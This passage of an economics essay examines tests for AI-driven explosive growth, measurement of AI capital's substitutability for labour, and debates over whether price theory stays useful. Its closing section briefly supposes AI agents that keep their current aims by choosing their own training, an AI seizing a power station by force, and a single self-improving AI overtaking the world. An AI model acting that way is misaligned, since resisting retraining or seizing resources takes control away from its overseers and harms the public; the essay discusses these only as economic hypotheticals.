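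| Reading on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth of energy consumption |

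Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note revised in August, lists two indicators as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral for May. Only one had moved up by July, and the lab saw no decisive sign of transformation.

Both of the strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. They show that capital and software are still gaining ground, but not that they have started gaining it faster. Suppose an indicator rose by 0.2 points a year before 2010 and has kept doing so. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level. If its normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 point, it counts as strong evidence even though its trend has not changed. The lab chose this method because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence.

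Some mild readings are also expected by chance. If nothing unusual were happening and every trend had stopped in 2010, each indicator would have a one in five chance of counting as mild or strong evidence, so between two and three of the twelve would do so on average. Six would be surprising if the indicators were independent, but several overlap; software, for instance, appears in two. Information-processing equipment has only returned to the share it had in the early 2000s, and no explosion followed then.

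I think the neutral result for electronics is the most informative of the twelve. An explosion through capital accumulation requires machines to make machines with ever less labour, and the industry that makes chips shows no movement in that direction yet.

### Why a test can be positive without an explosion

Capital's share of income can rise even when nothing is replacing workers. Suppose a firm pays $65 to workers and $35 to the owners of its machines for every $100 of output. Without adding any machines, it then gains enough market power to charge $110 for the same goods. Labour's share falls from 65 to 59 percent, a drop that would take more than a decade under the trend Nordhaus extrapolated.

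A shift toward software doesn't guarantee faster growth either. In *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Goraya documents a change in American production over three decades that favoured software and other intangible capital. In the paper's model, this change makes firms larger and alters income shares, but productivity declines, partly because firms find it costlier to adjust their investment. Judged by income shares alone, the change would look something like the start of Nordhaus's explosion.

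### Why a test can be negative when one is coming

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why productivity statistics may look worst at the start of a technological transformation. Firms invest in reorganising around the new technology, but the statistics don't record this investment. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from serving customers to reorganising the business, its measured output falls by about 5 percent, although those workers are building something valuable. Later the firm produces more with no increase in its measured capital, so the statistics overstate its productivity growth.

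Unrecorded investment could hide the beginning of an acceleration in growth, but hardly an explosion. To lower measured growth by 10 percentage points for three years in a row, it would have to rise by about a tenth of output every year, until it made up almost a third of output.

A rush to build can also make capital goods more expensive at first, as Carollo and colleagues found for data-centre inputs. An analyst who applied Nordhaus's price test mechanically in 2026 might therefore count price rises caused by the investment boom as evidence against an approaching singularity.

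National averages can miss substitution that has begun in one part of the labour market. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab studied payroll records for 4.6 million American workers and found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year among workers aged 22 to 25. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Workers of that age make up only 7.4 percent of the sample across all occupations, so even a steep fall in their employment barely affects the total. Economists disagree about the cause. One study finds a similar pattern in Denmark that is unrelated to whether firms encourage their staff to use AI, and another attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

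A deeper objection is that elasticities measured in the past describe machines that people operate. Trammell and Korinek argue that fully automating production would break the "Kaldor facts", regularities such as fairly steady growth and a stable labour share that have long held in the leading economies. Estimates of σ come from the period when those regularities held. The example of the million-dollar robot showed that such an estimate can be correct and still give no sign of an approaching singularity.

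### Hanson's objection and a forum debate

Negative results count against the particular model being tested, but growth could explode in other ways. Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that four of Nordhaus's six predictions about production had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates of σ were also below 1. He asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better.

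Nordhaus's share tests could stay negative for a long time even as growth accelerates. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth speeds up while capital's share hardly moves, and automated research could also raise growth with little change in spending. A century of unremarkable data is also compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, because the acceleration it describes can be very slow. Their model is therefore harder to refute than Nordhaus's, which is a weakness.

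In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum thread about the 2021 article, one participant objects that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a much more "opinionated" model than forecasts that simply extend the long history of growth. The participant still takes the slow decades seriously, because acceleration tends to come in clusters and a period of stagnation therefore makes further stagnation more likely. The participant guesses that this delays any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the participant puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, but keeps a meaningful probability on one arriving soon. This is more careful than using the tests to predict a date, since they can lower the odds of an early explosion but come nowhere near ruling it out.

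### Watching the rental price of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking both the share of income that goes to AI capital and the price of renting that capital. Together these give an estimate of σ, by the same algebra that Nordhaus applied to consumers' spending. Suppose the rental price falls by 40 percent relative to wages. If AI capital's income rises by 10 percent relative to labour's, σ is about 1.2. If AI capital's relative income instead falls by 10 percent, σ is about 0.8. Both measures are needed because a falling rental price shows that AI producers are becoming more efficient, but not whether AI is replacing workers, and a rising income share could come from market power.

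Statisticians currently measure both income shares and prices badly. A hospital that buys its own AI servers owns capital, but if it pays for a cloud subscription instead, the accounts record the purchase of an ordinary service and the capital income shows up in the software industry. Official price indexes miss much of the improvement in quality. A few companies make most of the investment in leading models, so an elasticity calculated for the whole economy mainly reflects what happens inside those companies.

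Timing is also a problem, because a few years of data show only the short-run elasticity and the rental price can rise temporarily during a boom.

A very large fall in price would make the test much sharper. If the rental price falls by 10 percent relative to wages, AI capital's income relative to labour's rises by about 5 percent when σ is 1.5 and falls by about 5 percent when σ is 0.5. Ordinary fluctuations could hide either change. If the price falls tenfold, the ratio more than triples in the first case and drops by about two thirds in the second. Rapid price declines may therefore allow economists to determine within a decade whether σ is above or below 1, which they could not do with seventy years of national accounts.

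### What would change each side's mind

Someone who shares Nordhaus's doubts should start to reconsider if AI capital's income rose relative to labour's while its rental price fell, not only in the firms that make AI but also in hospitals, law firms and building companies. A steady rise in the network-adjusted capital share for electronics would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that machines could make more machines with less human help. Moll and Imas have bet against 15 percent growth in any year through 2033. Growth that fast would prove them wrong, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

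People who expect explosive growth from substituting AI for labour should become less confident if AI's rental price fell tenfold, firms had ten years to reorganise, and AI capital's income still fell relative to wages. That would suggest the tasks machines can't do were holding back the rest. Those who expect automated research to drive the explosion could reasonably ignore this result, but should also become less confident if a tenfold increase in automated research effort left the pace of technical progress unchanged.

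Anyone who believes that no sign of a singularity will appear until machines cross some threshold should say what the threshold is and how to recognise it. Otherwise, a decade without signs could never count against the view.

Although the tracker has found nothing decisive, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, helped to organise a statement in July 2026 that calls for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Its signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement, presented in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns that the transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and far quicker. This warning is consistent with the tracker's findings, because the lab built the tracker from direct measures of economic impact and left out more speculative leading indicators. How much time such measures leave to prepare depends on how fast technology improves.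 In the run at the start of this section, the capital share takes 45 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. If everything happened four times as fast, it would take about 11.

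## Whether price theory stays useful as a way of reasoning

Whether prices survive explosive growth is a separate question from whether human analysts will still learn much from price theory. Markets had prices for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of them, and could keep them after economists abandon the theory. The theory could also remain useful without market prices, since even a planner who charged nobody for anything would need shadow prices.

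### An obituary for price theory

Cowen argues that price theory has already become a niche within economics, and that in less than 20 years economists may see marginal reasoning as a historical curiosity. Between 1963 and 2011, the share of theoretical papers in three top journals fell by 31.6 percentage points. When he asks job candidates price theory questions, well over half don't give really good answers, though most come from leading graduate programmes.

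His main example is finance, which has the best data and the most money at stake. In the 1960s, economists explained the returns on shares by investors' dislike of risk, which follows from the diminishing marginal value of money. In 1992, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed that the resulting measure of risk hardly predicted returns. Many economists turned to models with a handful of "factors", each of which is the return on a portfolio of shares chosen by some characteristic, such as company size.

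*APT or “AIPT”?* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to turn 130 characteristics of American shares into 360,000 factors, a thousand for every month of data used to fit the model. On later data, the model's pricing errors, the part of shares' average returns that it failed to explain, were 54.8 percent smaller than those of a six-factor model based on Fama and French's work. Condensing the factors into a smaller number made the model worse. Cowen asks what intuitions anyone could build on 360,000 factors.

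His argument is about research methods, and nearly all his evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates. Explosive growth could strengthen or weaken his argument. Economists would have far more computing power for fitting such models, but their past data would be a poorer guide to the future.

### What the giant model measures

In a revised version of their paper, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) use marginal value to interpret their model. Share prices depend on how much investors value an extra dollar in good times and in bad, so a model that prices shares better should also track that value better, and with it investors' expectations about the economy. Price theory therefore gave them a reason to look for a link between the model's portfolio and the economy, and they found that an unusually good year for the portfolio predicts a rise of about 3 percent in industrial production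 over three years.

A related model shows why it helps to know how a prediction works. It forecasts the American stock market from 12,000 transformations of 15 variables, using only 12 months of data at a time. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel 2025) shows that its forecast is roughly an average of the past year's returns, with the most weight on the months that most resemble the present. Those are usually the latest months, so the model mostly predicts that recent movements will continue. When Nagel tested it on artificial returns that tended to reverse, it still predicted continuation, and trading on its forecasts lost money.

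Nagel thinks this reasoning applies only partly to models like the one with 360,000 factors, which can also learn by comparing thousands of shares. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that such criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. The giant model may well have learned something real, but an investor can't tell from its record alone when it will stop working.

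### Four replies

In *Price theory. RIP?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that bigger models make price theory more necessary, because somebody has to judge whether the patterns they find reflect real behaviour or chance. He also points out that Cowen uses price theory to explain its decline. In Cowen's account, once most economists understand marginal reasoning, nobody gains much by understanding it slightly better, so they compete on other things.

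Albrecht's example is the inflation that followed the pandemic, which many people blamed on greedy firms because profits rose with prices. He replies that firms can pass on only part of a cost increase, so wider margins are a sign of stronger demand. This is true if every extra dollar on the price loses a firm the same number of sales, because a $2 rise in cost then raises its most profitable price by $1. But for a firm like the computing monopolist described earlier, whose most profitable price is always twice its cost, a $2 rise in cost raises the price by $4, and the margin widens without any change in demand. Price theory shows that how a cost increase affects margins depends on how customers respond to higher prices, but economists still need data to measure that response.

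*AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* (Kiesling 2026) applies reasoning about relative prices to economics research itself. AI makes it easier to search the literature, write code and draft papers, so skill at these tasks distinguishes researchers less than it used to. Judgement about which questions matter and which findings would hold elsewhere becomes relatively scarce and therefore more valuable, as does the work of referees, who have many more new papers to review.

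This conclusion assumes that AI remains worse at judgement than at routine research. If AI caught up, judgement would become cheap too, just as the cost of machine translation limits a translator's wage. Kiesling's method would still explain what had happened, but economists might no longer earn a living by applying it. This would fit Cowen's forecast that "marginalism will not die, but we will automate it".

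Yuyu Chen, an economist at Peking University, expects price theory to return for another reason. Chen argues in an essay that once AI can produce almost anything, the hard part will be finding out what is worth producing. People often don't know what they want until they see a product and its price, so society has to discover this through market experiments. This updates Hayek's argument, but it supports the use of prices more than the use of price theory, because a firm doesn't need an economist to learn from its sales that nobody wants its product.

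Followers of Menger, the founder of the Austrian school, have long distrusted the statistical approach that Jevons favoured. Mises Wire's *Today's AIs Show the Marginal Revolution's Unfinished Business* argues that data can describe what happened but only theory can explain why. It suggests that economists may have to return to Menger's approach from the 1870s if AI now beats them at statistics. It also claims that language models have no theory. But Cowen notes that the best ones answer questions about marginalism very well, and an analyst can ask such a model for an explanation as well as a forecast. The Austrian objection is therefore more convincing against models like the one with 360,000 factors.

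### Prediction outside the range of past data

Cowen also describes a chess program from Google DeepMind that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It learned from 15 billion positions that another program had graded. This works well because the rules of chess don't change. If stalemate counted as a win, many of the grades would be wrong, but a program that searches ahead using the rules would need only a small correction.

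Suppose law firms buy 100 hours of machine work a week when it costs $80 an hour and 120 hours when it costs $40, all for jobs that people can't do fast enough. They also employ clerks at $20 an hour. A forecaster who extends the pattern to a price of $10 would expect firms to buy about 173 hours. But below $20 the machines are cheaper than clerks, so firms might also give them thousands of hours of clerks' work. An analyst couldn't see this jump coming from the purchase data alone, but one who asked why firms buy machine work would check what clerks cost and expect a jump, without knowing its size. An economist who assumed a constant elasticity would miss it, as in the example of the million-dollar robot.

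Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. People adapt when policies change, so patterns in their past behaviour may no longer hold. *Predictive economics* (2025), which favours wider use of machine learning, accepts that the critique still applies and recommends combining prediction with theory.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the problem on simulated economies. Neural networks trained on an economy's ordinary history predicted its next step accurately in ordinary conditions, but their errors rose to as much as 40 times the usual level after extremely large shocks. Xu then trained the same networks on rare events and new policies generated by the economic model. This training roughly halved the errors after large shocks, and cut errors by a factor of 10 to 280 where a new policy moved the economy into unfamiliar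 conditions. But the simulated economies follow the economic model by construction, so the experiment shows how useful it is to know an economy's rules without testing whether economists know the rules of the real one.

Experiments with people avoid that circularity. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) used data in which people said what guaranteed payment they would value as much as a given gamble. When the researchers fitted and tested their models on the same group of people, machine learning usually predicted slightly better than economic models. They then tested the models on new groups and divided each error by the lowest error any of their methods could achieve for that group.

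| Method | Low end of the range (5th percentile) | High end of the range (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic model (prospect theory) | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Machine learning (random forest) | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The economic model was much less likely to go badly wrong. But its advantage disappeared when the new group faced the same gambles as the old one, so the model seems to have helped with unfamiliar choices rather than unfamiliar people. This is encouraging for price theory, since explosive growth would give people many unfamiliar choices. Still, a new gamble is a small change compared with a thousandfold fall in a price. Prospect theory also includes misjudged probabilities and a particular dislike of losses, which textbook price theory usually leaves out. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, says economists need more evidence to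 know how widely the result applies.

Machine learning can also help economists find better explanations. Liang describes a study of simple games in which an algorithm predicted players' moves better than the leading economic models. The researchers looked at the games that only the algorithm got right, and noticed that the players were avoiding risk. After they added risk aversion to one of the economic models, that model predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well on new games.

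Knowing why people respond to incentives doesn't make distant forecasts easy, though. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, describes machine-learning forecasts as fragile when the economy changes, but also describes economists' structural models as hard to extend to long horizons. In Nordhaus's model, for example, a small error in σ can shift the predicted date of explosive growth by more than a century.

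### Predicting beyond a singularity

Some people think that no theory could predict anything after a singularity. The argument goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), who predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. People often compare the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, because no signal from behind the horizon can reach an outside observer.

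Vinge's own claim was weaker. Hanson collected comments from thirteen people for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and Vinge answered them. In the email discussion that followed, Vinge (1998) wrote that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which leaves open that people could predict some of it. He compared the likely change to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He also enjoyed speculating about what would come afterwards, which frustrated Hanson, who had hoped for a more specific claim to examine.

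If nothing were predictable, nobody could predict that prices would disappear either. People can sometimes predict results without understanding the mind that produces them. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't guess its next move but can be confident that it will win. Likewise, someone who couldn't imagine what a superhuman investor would build could still expect it to use less electricity per task if electricity became expensive relative to chips, provided it had other uses for the money.

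The argument also applies only if superhuman minds appear, and the explosion in Nordhaus's model doesn't require them.

Hanson treated Vinge's thesis as a claim about timing. Most people would accept that the world could change beyond recognition in a billion years, but Vinge expected it to happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Economics can help assess that timing, because building factories and training workers take time even when the ideas are brilliant.

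Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies ordinary economics to a world of "ems", software copies of particular human brains. Because an em is cheap to copy, employers would add copies until an em's wage fell close to the cost of running it. Copying also changes which skills are worth paying for. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and a firm makes a thousand copies of her, the training costs $1,000 per copy. Employers would therefore train a few exceptional people and copy them many times. Hanson suggests that such an economy might double every month or so.

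On his blog, Hanson quotes Vinge, who thought an earlier article of this kind produced "spectacular insights" by concentrating on the economics. Hanson's work shows that price theory can give definite answers about a very strange economy. But ems are copies of people and want what people want, so his work is much weaker evidence that the theory would work for minds with strange aims.

### What price theory needs from its agents

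The agents in price theory need scarce means, aims stable enough to show up in their choices, and some way to give up one thing for another, either by trading or by moving resources between their own projects. They don't have to be human, selfish or conscious.

Scarcity is the least likely of these to fail. Even a very rich agent has to choose between projects, as in the example of the city-sized telescope, unless it already has everything it wants.

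People's responses to prices can be predictable even if they have no stable aims. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand can fall when prices rise even if people choose at random. Suppose a thousand shoppers each have $100 and split it randomly between bread and cheese. On average they spend $50 on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each but only 25 at $2. An analyst could predict that fall without knowing anything about their tastes. But it would make little sense to say that the prices had guided these shoppers well, since the shoppers had no aims.

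AI agents' aims could also change all at once. Suppose a developer retrains a million purchasing agents in the same week that chips become cheaper, and the agents' chip purchases double. Nobody could tell from the totals how much of the increase came from the lower price, and elasticities measured before the retraining would be of little use. Agents that choose their own training might be more predictable, because an agent usually has a reason to keep its current aims: it would stop working towards them if they changed.

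Trade depends on agents being unable or unwilling to take what they want by force. If an AI could seize a $1 billion power station at a cost of $10 million, an analyst could still predict the seizure by comparing costs and benefits. But the station's market price would no longer show who could make the best use of it.

Even without force, trade could disappear if one system came to own everything. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to spread among many competitors who traded with one another.

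An analyst studying many competitors doesn't need to know what each one wants, because competitors that waste resources tend to lose them to more efficient ones. A single owner of everything has no competitors, so its aims alone determine what it does. It would still need to weigh one use of energy against another, but an outsider who didn't know its aims couldn't work out what a kilowatt-hour was worth to it.
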